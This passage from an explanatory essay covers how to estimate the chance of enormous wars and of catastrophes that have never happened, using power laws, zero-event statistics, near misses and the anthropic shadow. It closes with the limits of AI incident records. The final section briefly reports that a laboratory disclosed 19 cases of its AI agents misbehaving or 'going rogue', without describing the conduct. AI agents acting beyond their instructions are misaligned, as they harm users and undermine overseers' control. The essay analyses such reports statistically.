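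This difference would help explain why there are relatively few enormous civil wars. *The Evolution of Civil War Severity, 1816–2005* (Miranda, Perondi and Gleditsch, 2016) had already found that civil war sizes do not seem to follow a power law. But the evidence about interstate wars is thin, with only 97 escalation factors from 18 conflicts, compared with 1,415 factors from 188 civil conflicts. The analysis could easily have missed a modest tendency for large interstate wars to de-escalate.

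The team then simulated interstate wars and compared them with the 95 on the COW list. When every war kept its initial intensity, the simulations did not produce the largest wars. When fighting could escalate, the results came close to the real record but had slightly too few of the very largest wars, a shortfall that disappeared when the team made escalation stronger.

The simulation without escalation failed differently for civil wars, producing enough very large wars but too few with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. The team considers the simulation's success with the largest civil wars misleading, because it leaves out their tendency to de-escalate. Still, the finding that simulations need escalation to reproduce the largest wars applies only to wars between states.

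Even for those, the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The escalation factors came from civil wars, and the team assumed that interstate wars start at twenty times the intensity. The team also chose how much to strengthen the escalation. According to the appendix, it squared each factor, which halves the tail exponent from 1.1 to 0.55, almost exactly the 0.53 that Clauset had found for interstate wars. The main text instead describes drawing two factors for each year, which would leave the exponent at 1.1. The preprint of *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* said that escalation explains Richardson's power law, but the version that *Science Advances* published in August 2026 calls it only "a plausible mechanism" for the law.

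Yearly figures also don't show escalation within a war's first year. Hundreds of thousands of soldiers died in the first five months of the First World War, so by this measure the war was intense from the start. The team still reasonably uses it as an example of escalation, because alliances turned a quarrel over an assassination into a European war within weeks.

All the escalation data come from after 1945, so they cannot show whether wars escalated more easily before then. They do show that wars could still escalate very quickly during the long peace, but they are much weaker evidence about a war between nuclear powers. Most of the tenfold increases began at a few hundred or a few thousand deaths, and the leaders of nuclear states may have much stronger reasons to stop before a war kills millions.

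### Braumoeller's warning about escalation

Braumoeller thought the danger of escalation had not changed. In Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimates a 2 percent chance that a war with 1,000 battle deaths becomes as devastating to combatants as the First World War. If people keep fighting 50 wars per century, he estimates a 13 percent chance that at least one war in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 percent of humanity in battle, or at least 70 million people. Extending Clauset's power law to 70 million deaths gives a similar figure, about 19 percent. But both estimates rely on COW data and on extending a curve well beyond the largest recorded war, so their agreement adds little support for either.

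Braumoeller argues that wars escalate because leaders hate to lose. Each decision to keep fighting can seem reasonable, and even reversible, until the war is catastrophic. This plausibly explains why many wars grow, but he goes too far when he infers from the power law that only chance separates a small war from a very large one. Wars with quite different causes can produce a power law when they are combined, just as a city's incomes can follow a smooth curve even though doctors and bus drivers earn them in different ways.

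Leaders' control over escalation also matters. A War on the Rocks article about Ukraine describes escalation as a risk "not entirely under anyone's control". Clauset's team suggests that Western governments may have prevented a dramatic Russian escalation by increasing their military aid slowly. If they are right, the chance of escalation depends partly on policy, and a fixed distribution of escalation factors only summarizes how leaders behaved in the past.

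### The case that the causes have changed

The best-known explanation for the long peace is nuclear deterrence, the fear that a war between nuclear powers would destroy both sides. This is a good reason to expect fewer wars between those powers, but it cannot explain any decline before the 1940s, and it has not stopped nuclear powers from attacking countries without nuclear weapons.

The military historian Azar Gat thinks the decline began much earlier. *Is War Declining* (Gat 2019) points out that the three longest periods of peace among the modern great powers all came after 1815: from 1815 to 1854, from 1871 to 1914, and since 1945. In the century after 1815, industrializing countries fought each other about a third as often as in previous centuries. Gat attributes this to industrialization and trade, which he thinks made peace more profitable rather than war more expensive. When wealth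 came mainly from land, a state could grow rich by taking land from its neighbors. Industrial economies can grow without conquest, and with open trade a country can buy resources without ruling the place they come from.

The two World Wars are the obvious objection to Gat's argument. Gat replies that the great powers had returned to protectionism and were dividing the world into closed empires, so Germany and Japan had reason to fear being shut out. This is plausible, but it means that the pacifying effect of trade depends on policies that governments can reverse. Two of Gat's three long periods of peace also ended in wars between great powers, including the First World War.

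Others emphasize democracy or a change in attitudes to war. Gat accepts that liberal democracies rarely fight each other today, but notes that ancient democracies fought each other and that authoritarian states also became less warlike after 1815. He is more skeptical of Mueller's view that people came to see war as senseless, since Buddhism and Christianity had condemned war for many centuries without much effect. Mueller (2024), in *Rewind and Reconnoiter*, revisited a 2021 essay in which he had argued that interstate war was in decline and that international society no longer needed it. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The invasion shows that the norm against interstate war does not constrain every major power, though a single invasion does not refute a claim about a long-term trend.

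Peacekeeping is a more practical explanation, especially for the fall in the number of conflicts after the Cold War. But peacekeepers mostly work in civil wars and smaller conflicts, so even if they are very effective there, we can infer little about war between great powers. Cato Unbound's *A More Secure World?* (2011) predicted that the forces behind the fall would probably last or grow stronger. By 2025 the number of conflicts was at a record high, and *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that more people died in them than in any year since 1994, so either those forces weakened or something else outweighed them.

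Another suggestion is that the great powers learned from the Korean War to keep their conflicts limited. American and Chinese troops killed each other in large numbers there and have not fought openly since. This would fit the evidence for a change around 1950. But people can find a lesson in almost any war in hindsight, and the lessons people drew from the First World War did not prevent the Second.

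### Objections to the causal case

The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson object that the cultural changes in such explanations are largely effects of material and institutional ones. If so, the cultural changes are not an independent protection against war, and a long list of reasons for peace is less reassuring than it seems. If trade, democracy and anti-war norms each had a 10 percent chance of failing, and those chances were independent, all three would have a 0.1 percent chance of failing together. If all three depended on the same prosperity, that chance could be as high as 10 percent.

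Bradley Thayer, another political scientist, doubts that the forces behind the Western peace reach far beyond the West. Gat partly agrees, and describes the developed world as a zone of peace whose members may still have to fight countries outside it. He considers the rise of authoritarian capitalist powers, above all China, perhaps the most serious challenge to the trend. These powers benefit from trade, but they do not share the mutual trust that exists between democracies. This complicates forecasts of enormous wars, because such a war is more likely to begin between the United States and China than between France and Germany.

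Braumoeller thought that international orders, such as the Western liberal one, keep the peace among their members but make war between rival orders more likely. Fazal's review *Is War in Decline?* (2025) concludes that wars between great powers have declined since 1945 but that war in general may not have. It finds that international norms and laws have changed how governments talk about war more than whether they fight. The causes remain contested, and *Is the decline of war a delusion?* (Gartzke, Spagat and colleagues, 2025) brought together sixteen scholars to debate just one explanation, Gat's.

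The case for a real change is strongest for wars between rich democracies, where several of these causes apply at once and governments no longer prepare to fight each other. It is weaker for wars between nuclear rivals, whose peace depends much more on deterrence.

### Fewer wars that kill more people

The same cause can make wars less frequent and more severe. An alliance can deter an attack on any of its members, but if deterrence fails, it can bring all of them into the war. Fear of a costly war may lead governments to settle minor disputes peacefully, so the wars that do begin are over matters for which they will accept enormous losses. Vision of Humanity, the website of the Global Peace Index, separates the causes of conflict from nine factors that make conflicts intensify.

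Nuclear weapons are the most important example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they make great-power wars ten times as rare but a hundred times as deadly:

- Without nuclear weapons: one war every 20 years × 2 million deaths = 100,000 deaths per year on average
- With nuclear weapons: one war every 200 years × 200 million deaths = 1 million deaths per year on average

Great-power wars are 90 percent less frequent in the second case, the world with nuclear weapons, but the expected toll is ten times as high. People living there would probably not notice the greater danger, because they would have a 67 percent chance of going 81 years without such a war. In the world without nuclear weapons, the chance would be under 2 percent. Eighty-one years without a great-power war would therefore be strong evidence that these wars had become rarer, even if the world had become more dangerous.

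Deterrence reduces expected deaths only if it makes wars rarer by a larger factor than it makes them deadlier. In this example, nuclear wars would have to occur less than once every 2,000 years. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without one would be 96 percent instead of 67 percent, so the peace since 1945 is only weak evidence about whether deterrence saves lives on average. The average death toll is also a guess, since no two nuclear powers have fought an all-out nuclear war.

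Gat rejects the general idea that wars have become fewer but more ruinous. He argues that modern wars have not been deadlier than older ones relative to population. Athens lost between a quarter and a third of its people in the Peloponnesian War, a larger share than Germany lost in both World Wars combined. Rome lost about a quarter of its men of military age in the first three years of the Second Punic War. He adds that improvements in attack and defense tend to offset each other.

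These examples are good evidence that industrial weapons had not made war exceptionally deadly per head by 1945. They are little help with nuclear war, because no country could reliably stop a large missile attack. Athens took decades to lose so many people, which left time to make peace, whereas a nuclear war could kill a similar share of a country's population in a day.

### The puzzle of a stable record

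Since 1823, the world's population, the number of states, trade, medicine and weapons have changed greatly, yet the frequency and sizes of interstate wars still fit a model with fixed rules. Clauset calls this "a profound mystery for which we have no explanation", but suggests several possibilities.

Trends in different kinds of conflict may hide each other. Many measures of violence have fallen, but military disputes short of war and terrorist attacks seem to have become more common. The forces that promote peace may also eventually provoke a reaction. Globalization, for example, ties economies together but may also strengthen nationalism, which can make war more likely. These two effects could balance over a long period, although there is no obvious reason they would balance exactly.

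He also thinks peace in Europe may be connected to the increase in wars elsewhere. The Cold War offers some support for this, since the superpowers avoided fighting each other directly but armed opposing sides in Vietnam and Afghanistan. If conflict did shift between regions, the number of large wars could have stayed stable while the risk of an enormous one fell. A war between two poor countries can easily kill 30,000 soldiers, but it is unlikely to kill 16 million unless great powers join.

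Population growth could produce a similar balance. Suppose that tripling the world's population makes every war three times as deadly. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 0.53, wars above any given size would become 3^0.53, or about 1.8, times as common. If wars also began 44 percent less often, the number of large wars would stay the same. The Project Mars data roughly fit this pattern, since wars began less often after 1950 but the largest ones did not become noticeably rarer. However, this explanation assumes that war sizes grow in proportion to population, and the evidence for that is weak.

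*Escalation dynamics* suggests another explanation. If wars grow by multiplication, the shape of the tail depends mostly on how fighting changes from year to year, while weapons or population may mainly affect its initial intensity. Doubling every war's initial intensity would double its size but leave the tail exponent unchanged. Leaders' reluctance to accept defeat may have changed much less since 1823 than their weapons have.

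The record's stability is also less puzzling than it seems, because the record would look stable even after substantial changes. If every war became twice as deadly, large wars would be about 44 percent more common, and a test on 64 years of COW data would detect that increase only about a quarter of the time. The stability also depends partly on the list of wars used, since the frequency of war changes much more in Project Mars. *Is War Less Deadly?* measures wars relative to countries' opportunities to fight. By that measure, the tendency to go to war has been mostly stable for two centuries, apart from an unusually peaceful early nineteenth century and the era of the World Wars. Those exceptions are large enough that "stable" describes the long-run average much better than it describes any one generation's experience.

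## Estimating catastrophes that have never happened

The record contains only one war the size of the Second World War, and no examples of some other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed sides or human extinction. A count of zero is consistent with either no danger or a serious danger that has not struck yet, though it does limit how large the danger can be.

### What zero events rule out

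As with the gaps between wars, the chance of *n* years without an event at a constant yearly rate *r* is about *e*^(−*rn*). Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the usual 5 percent test would not reject:

*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, the 81 years without a nuclear war from 1946 through 2026 are compatible with yearly chances up to 3/81, or 3.7 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next century would be about 98 percent. Starting the count in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb, raises the limit slightly, to 3.9 percent.

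The rule gives an upper limit, not a best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, warn doctors not to confuse the two. If a hospital stops monitoring the hearts of low-risk patients and the first 100 come to no harm, the upper limit on the risk is 3 percent. For a single best estimate, they suggest 2/(5*n*), which they chose to keep the largest expected error small. It gives 0.4 percent for the hospital and about 0.5 percent a year for nuclear war.

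The upper limit is still more useful than an estimate of zero. White (2013), in another published response to Clauset and Woodard's work on terrorism, points out that nobody had assassinated an American president before 1865. A forecaster who relied on that record in 1864 would have expected no assassinations in the next forty years, but there were three by 1901. After 75 years without an assassination, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 4 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of three or more assassinations by 1901 was nearly 20 percent.

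### Laplace's rule and the choice of prior

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to get a single estimate from such a record. Treat every possible yearly chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand, then update on what happened. After *s* events in *n* years, the chance of an event next year is

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

This is called the rule of succession. For nuclear war it gives 1/83, or 1.2 percent. The calculation is equivalent to adding two years to the observed record, one with a nuclear war and one without.

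Laplace's prior is a strange assumption, because it implies a 50 percent chance of nuclear war in 1946 alone and only a 1 in 82 chance of getting through all 81 years without one. Other priors meant to represent ignorance give different answers. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares several. One of them, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on chances near 0 and 1, and would give 0.6 percent a year for nuclear war. Another common prior gives exactly zero. The choice of prior determines the result here, though it would hardly matter if the record contained many events.

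Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend a prior that reflects real information. The next table uses such priors for three hypothetical people whose views in 1945 carried as much weight as 100 years of observations.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war, as believed in 1945 | After 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.55% |
| 0.1% | 0.055% |

All three lower their estimates by the same 45 percent, so they still disagree by a factor of 100. Each should find the quiet years reassuring, but they cannot use those years to determine who was right.

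Data on similar cases can narrow an estimate. In a medical example from Winkler and colleagues, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8 percent. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients, and a prior centered on that figure gives an estimate of about 0.02 percent. That estimate is reliable only if the two agents are comparable, and nuclear war has no comparable precedent with a known rate.

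The upper limit is not always the cautious choice. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate would have put her chance of having the disorder below 2 percent, while using a best estimate of that rate put her chance at 5 percent. Overestimating the rate of false alarms made a real illness look less likely, and it would do the same for a real missile attack.

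### Smaller events

One way to estimate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe is to study smaller events of the same kind. Clauset and Woodard did this for attacks as deadly as the one on New York on September 11, 2001, which killed 2,749 people by the count they used. They took 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the September 11 attack before fitting their curves, so the calculation resembles one for an event that has never happened. The deadliest remaining attack killed about 500 people.

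The main estimates of the chance of such an attack during those forty years ranged from about 11 to 35 percent. Fitting attacks with different kinds of weapons separately raised the estimate to 56 percent, with an interval of 34 to 84 percent. An attack more than five times as large as any other in the data was therefore not extremely unlikely.

The method works less well for forecasting because it requires an estimate of how many attacks there will be. For 2012–2021, *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* gives a 4 to 12 percent chance of another such attack if there are 400 deadly attacks a year, and 64 to 94 percent if there are 10,000. The method also assumes that large and small attacks come from the same process, and Cui and colleagues showed that its intervals can be too narrow.

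Nuclear war poses a more basic problem because nobody has fought any small nuclear wars, so there are no data to fit a curve to. Extrapolating from conventional wars assumes that leaders escalate the same way whether or not they have nuclear weapons, which is the point in dispute.

### Near misses

Nuclear war came close in some of the 81 years that passed without one. In October 1960, an American warning system reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. According to *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010), a radar in Greenland had picked up its own echo from the Moon. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* describes the accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, where by one official account a single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

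Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, list 60 historical incidents that might have turned into nuclear war. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares such incidents to a tossed coin that teeters on its edge before falling on the safe side. Recording only how the coin landed loses the information that it teetered.

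But counting these incidents does not by itself lower the limit on the yearly risk of war. None of the 60 led to war, so by the rule of three each could have had up to a 3/60, or 5 percent, chance of doing so. Sixty incidents in 81 years, at 5 percent each, come to 3.7 percent a year, which is the limit we started with. *Science for Peace* counts 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984 alone, but a longer list gives the same limit, because the more alarms there were without a war, the less dangerous the average one must have been.

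Near misses add information only if someone can judge how close each one came. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) quotes President Kennedy's famous estimate that the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were "somewhere between one out of three and even". Spread over 81 years, that one crisis would contribute 0.4 to 0.6 percent a year. This figure is useful if Kennedy was right, but nobody can check his estimate, and he may have known too little about the other side. A single incident can also support opposite conclusions. The false alarm of 1960 suggests both that warning systems can fail badly and that the officers on duty knew better than to trust them.

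### Chains of causes

Analysts can also break a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. In the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the probability of a scenario is a series of conditional probabilities, meaning that each step's chance assumes the previous steps have already happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious false alarm occurs once every five years, 5 percent of these alarms come during a crisis, leaders believe 10 percent of those, and they launch in 20 percent of the cases in which they believe the alarm:

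0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 a year

Leaders who expect an attack are more likely to believe an alarm, so the 10 percent has to be the figure for a crisis rather than for normal times. Errors also multiply, so if each of the last three numbers could be three times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from 1 in 135,000 to 1 in 185. The chain also covers only one anticipated route to war.

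Baum and colleagues model 14 scenarios for nuclear war but do not estimate their probabilities. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, considers three routes to a nuclear war (a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates) and concludes that the chance of one over 66 years was above 50 percent, or a little over 1 percent a year. The absence of nuclear war does not refute this estimate, since at 1 percent a year the chance of 81 years without one is 44 percent. Hellman once called for full quantitative analysis of this kind to estimate the risk, but now prefers a simpler approach for a first estimate and would use the detailed analysis to find ways of reducing the danger. That seems the better use, because the analysis can reveal a weak step in the chain of events leading to war even when the overall probability is unknown.

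### Borrowed cases

When an event has never happened, researchers can estimate its probability from how often similar events have occurred. Those similar events are called the reference class, and the estimate can depend almost entirely on which class they choose. For nuclear war, one could use all wars between great powers, which occurred about once every 14 years before 1945, or only wars the size of the Second World War, which occurred once in 161 years. The first class gives a probability of 7 percent a year and the second 0.6 percent, though almost none of the states in either class had nuclear weapons.

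The method works better for natural extinction, because many other species have died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that the highest of several estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for one species. Species on the human branch of the evolutionary tree typically lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Humans may be safer than these relatives because they live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, but only humans build weapons that could end their own civilization.

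### When the calculation itself may be wrong

All of these methods can produce very small probabilities, and there is a general reason to distrust them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

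P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Its argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in a million chance of disaster, which is about a thousand times the report's estimate and accounts for almost all of the overall probability.

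Assuming only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Experts in the hard sciences also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of at most 8 megatons but got 15 because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium.

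The main example comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that the chance of it creating a form of matter able to consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk. For the later Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40), but no human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure.

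A flawed argument may err in either direction, but when the estimate is one in a billion, the true probability can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. Ord and colleagues admit that their own argument could also be flawed. If there were only a 10 percent chance that they are right to raise the estimate to one in a million, the result would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

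The formula's weak point is P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A bad proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge likely to collapse, and a physicist may have many other reasons to think that a collider will not destroy the Earth. If P(*X* | not *A*) were one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the correction would be negligible. So the formula does not establish that the risk is one in a million, but it does show that anyone who quotes one in a billion should give a reason to think the danger would be small even if the main argument failed. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider does this with a series of arguments, each of which applies if the previous one fails. Any black holes the collider produced should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped similar ones produced by cosmic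 rays and survived. If that reasoning also failed, the survival of very dense stars would still rule out dangerous black holes.

The same formula applies to the tail of war sizes. A power law with an illustrative cutoff put the chance that a large war kills a billion soldiers at 1 in 12 million, compared with 1 in 540 without it. Someone who is 90 percent sure of the cutoff should put the chance at about 1 in 5,400. The correction matters much less for estimates that start at several percent, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

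### The anthropic shadow

Unlike wars, human extinction can never appear in the records that humans study. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the past look safer than it was. They imagine a supervolcano that has a 50 percent chance of erupting in a given million years, and a 10 percent chance that humans survive if it does. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have no eruption and 500 would have one, which 50 populations would survive. Only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, or 9 percent, would find an eruption in their past, although the true chance is 5.5 times as high.

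The gap is larger for deadlier events. If an eruption always killed everyone, any surviving population would find no such eruptions in its past, whatever the true rate. Ćirković and colleagues therefore conclude that we should have no confidence in a rate estimated from such a record. They think the problem affects estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, to the extent that those estimates rely on traces left on Earth.

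Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument overlooks the evidence that survival itself provides, since life is more likely to have survived if deadly events are rare. Thomas concludes that this evidence cancels out the survivorship bias, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the risk.

An example shows the cancellation. Suppose a planet is either violent, with a 50 percent chance of an eruption in each period, or calm, with a 1 in 11 chance. In either case, life has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. The planet's inhabitants look back over eleven periods and find exactly one eruption.

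| Evidence | Chance if violent | Chance if calm | What it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | Calm, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | Violent, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | Calm, by 72 to 1 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record with one eruption is more typical of a violent planet. But survival was so unlikely on the violent planet that the whole record strongly favors the calm one. Thomas calls ignoring the first row base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes by reading a test result without considering how common the disease is.

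Some reply that people could not have observed anything except their own survival. Thomas responds by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth from Mars, where its eruptions cannot harm her. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, and nobody would tell her to disregard the fact that it survived. A human with the same geological data has the same evidence about volcanoes, and it is hard to see why that evidence should count for less because a human holds it.

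The disagreement is over whether one's own existence counts as evidence. Someone who takes it for granted must drop the first row, which leaves odds of 3.9 to 1 that the planet is violent. Thomas admits that his position depends on contested views about how people should reason when they do not know who or where they are. But his opponents need to explain why the Martian and the human should disagree, and unless they can, his argument seems stronger.

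The choice can change published estimates, though not always by much. Max Tegmark and Bostrom estimated how often a decay of empty space might destroy everything nearby. Their method, designed to avoid the shadow, implies an average of at least 2.5 billion years between such events. Thomas applies the rule of three to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang and gets at least 4.5 billion. The shadow hardly matters for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would probably leave people alive to record them.

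### Natural and human-made extinction

Humanity's survival is the longest useful record with a count of zero. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so the rule of three limits the risk of natural extinction to about 1 in 67,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use slightly different standards. They calculate that a yearly risk above 1 in 87,000 would have given humanity less than a 1 in 10 chance of surviving this long, and a risk above 1 in 14,000 less than a 1 in a million chance. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, tightens the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000. These limits cover every natural cause, including undiscovered ones that a list of known hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes would miss.

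Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked whether survivorship could have misled them. A species may need a long time to develop science, in which case only species lucky enough to survive that long can study their own records. If science depends on a chance step that could come at any time, this effect raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however unlikely the step. This is because, where extinction is frequent, the few species that develop science must do so quickly, so their histories are short. The limits fail only if science requires a nearly fixed wait of almost 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe. On Thomas's view, even a fixed wait would not weaken the limits.

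None of this applies to new technology, because the calculation assumes that the risk was the same throughout the record or has fallen. The risk from nuclear weapons was zero for nearly all of those 200,000 years. Humanity's survival before a technology existed is not evidence that it will survive that technology. The relevant record for nuclear weapons is about 81 years long, which is only enough to set an upper limit of 3.7 percent on the yearly chance that they cause extinction. That is some 2,500 times the limit for natural causes, but the difference comes from the lengths of the two records and does not show that nuclear weapons are more dangerous than volcanoes.

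Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made risks are greater, but they need other evidence to show it. If Kennedy's lower figure was right and 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars would end humanity, the risk of extinction in 1962 was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural extinction. 1962 was probably the worst year, though, and averaged over 81 years the crisis adds only about 1 in 240,000 a year, which is well below that limit and above only the strictest one. Their conclusion is plausible, since the crisis was not the only danger and nuclear weapons are not the only dangerous technology, but it depends on a guess about what fraction of nuclear wars would kill everyone.

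Some risks belong to both groups. A new disease may arise naturally and then spread by air travel, and a government could mistake an asteroid impact for an attack. The long record still helps with these risks, because it shows how much modern conditions would have to increase them to justify a given estimate. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous, or 870 times by the strictest limit.

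The newer a technology is, the less its safety record can rule out. Ten years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly chance of up to 26 percent, and three years with a chance of up to 63 percent. These limits come from solving (1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05 exactly, because the approximation 3/*n* is too rough for such short records. In a technology's first years, any estimate of its risk must therefore rest almost entirely on something other than its safety record.

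## What records of AI incidents can show

There are already thousands of recorded AI failures, nearly all far smaller than the disasters some researchers fear. For a few common kinds of failure, the record is long enough to measure a rate. Using the record to estimate the chance of a much larger failure raises the same difficulties as estimating the chance of an enormous war. Most entries also depend on what journalists chose to report.

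### The main records in 2026

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm from AI and merges reports of the same event into one numbered entry. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new entries for August through October 2025. The roundup for May through July 2026 (Atherton, 2026) lists 148, which brought the numbering to 1,618. If entries arrived at random at a constant rate, two three-month counts would differ by this much only about 0.4 percent of the time.

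But these dates show when editors added the entries, and some of the events happened years earlier. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, had noticed fake videos around an election in Kosovo and searched backward through the local press. That search produced at least 15 of the 148 entries. Without them, the p-value rises from 0.004 to about 0.04. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. He also told TIME that part of the long-run rise came from closer media scrutiny of AI.

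The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger and more automated record. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could. Language models have sorted the news into these categories since November 2024. Older entries came from a different method, and the OECD is still relabeling them, so a change in the count around that date may come from the change in method.

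The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026 and about 18,100 in early October. That is an increase of roughly 58 a day, although the monitor's methodology page gives the usual daily rate as 10 in one place and 30 in another. Some of the October entries are near-duplicates, such as two about the same fake video of an Indian actress. Others are only warnings, such as a hazard recorded when SoftBank's chief executive said that superintelligent AI could become dangerous.

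As with lists of wars, a trend in AI incidents can also depend on who compiled the list. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that each of the three most cited repositories defines an incident differently. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* adds that, as of 2024, experts had not agreed on what makes an incident "serious", and that the counts for past years keep changing.

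### Incidents per use

Even a perfect count of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous per use, because people use it more every year. New entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 47 percent between the two quarters above. Entries per use fell by about a quarter if the use of AI doubled over the same nine months, but rose by about a fifth if use grew by only 20 percent.

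The OECD divides incidents by the volume of AI news instead. The front page of its incident monitor says that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation of the same data, describes the share as stable. Either trend is weak evidence about safety, because a wave of articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share without preventing any harm.

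News coverage also changes as a harm becomes familiar. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's entries into 14 themes and finds that some receive a shrinking share of the coverage. A shrinking share could mean that a harm has become rarer, or that editors no longer consider it news.

A better denominator would be how much AI systems are used. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, suggests that insurers measure the number of requests or the amount of text a system processes. AI companies have these figures for their own products, but the public databases don't include them.

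### What laboratories disclose

AI companies can also find failures that never reach the news. In September 2026, OpenAI published six cases in which its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had misbehaved. These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By October 16 it had published 19 cases in all (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

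Most of the 19 date from May or June. This doesn't show that the agents behaved better afterward, because some cases take months to surface. OpenAI rated two of the four cases it published in October as critical, but it had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. Suppose ten serious cases occur every month and half of them take more than three months to come to light. A count made in October would then include most of the cases from May but fewer than half of those from September, so the record would appear to improve even though the number of cases per month had stayed the same.

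The company also decides what to look for and what to publish. An open laboratory with good monitoring will report more cases than a careless one, so case counts are a poor way to compare companies. Even one case can still prove that a kind of failure is possible. The nineteen cases cannot show how likely it is, because the total number of agent runs is unknown.

### The sizes of AI failures

Researchers need to know the size of each event to fit a tail like the one for wars. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* observes that public incident databases rarely, if ever, give the cost of an incident in dollars. The best substitute is a set of severity ratings from MIT, whose AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database.

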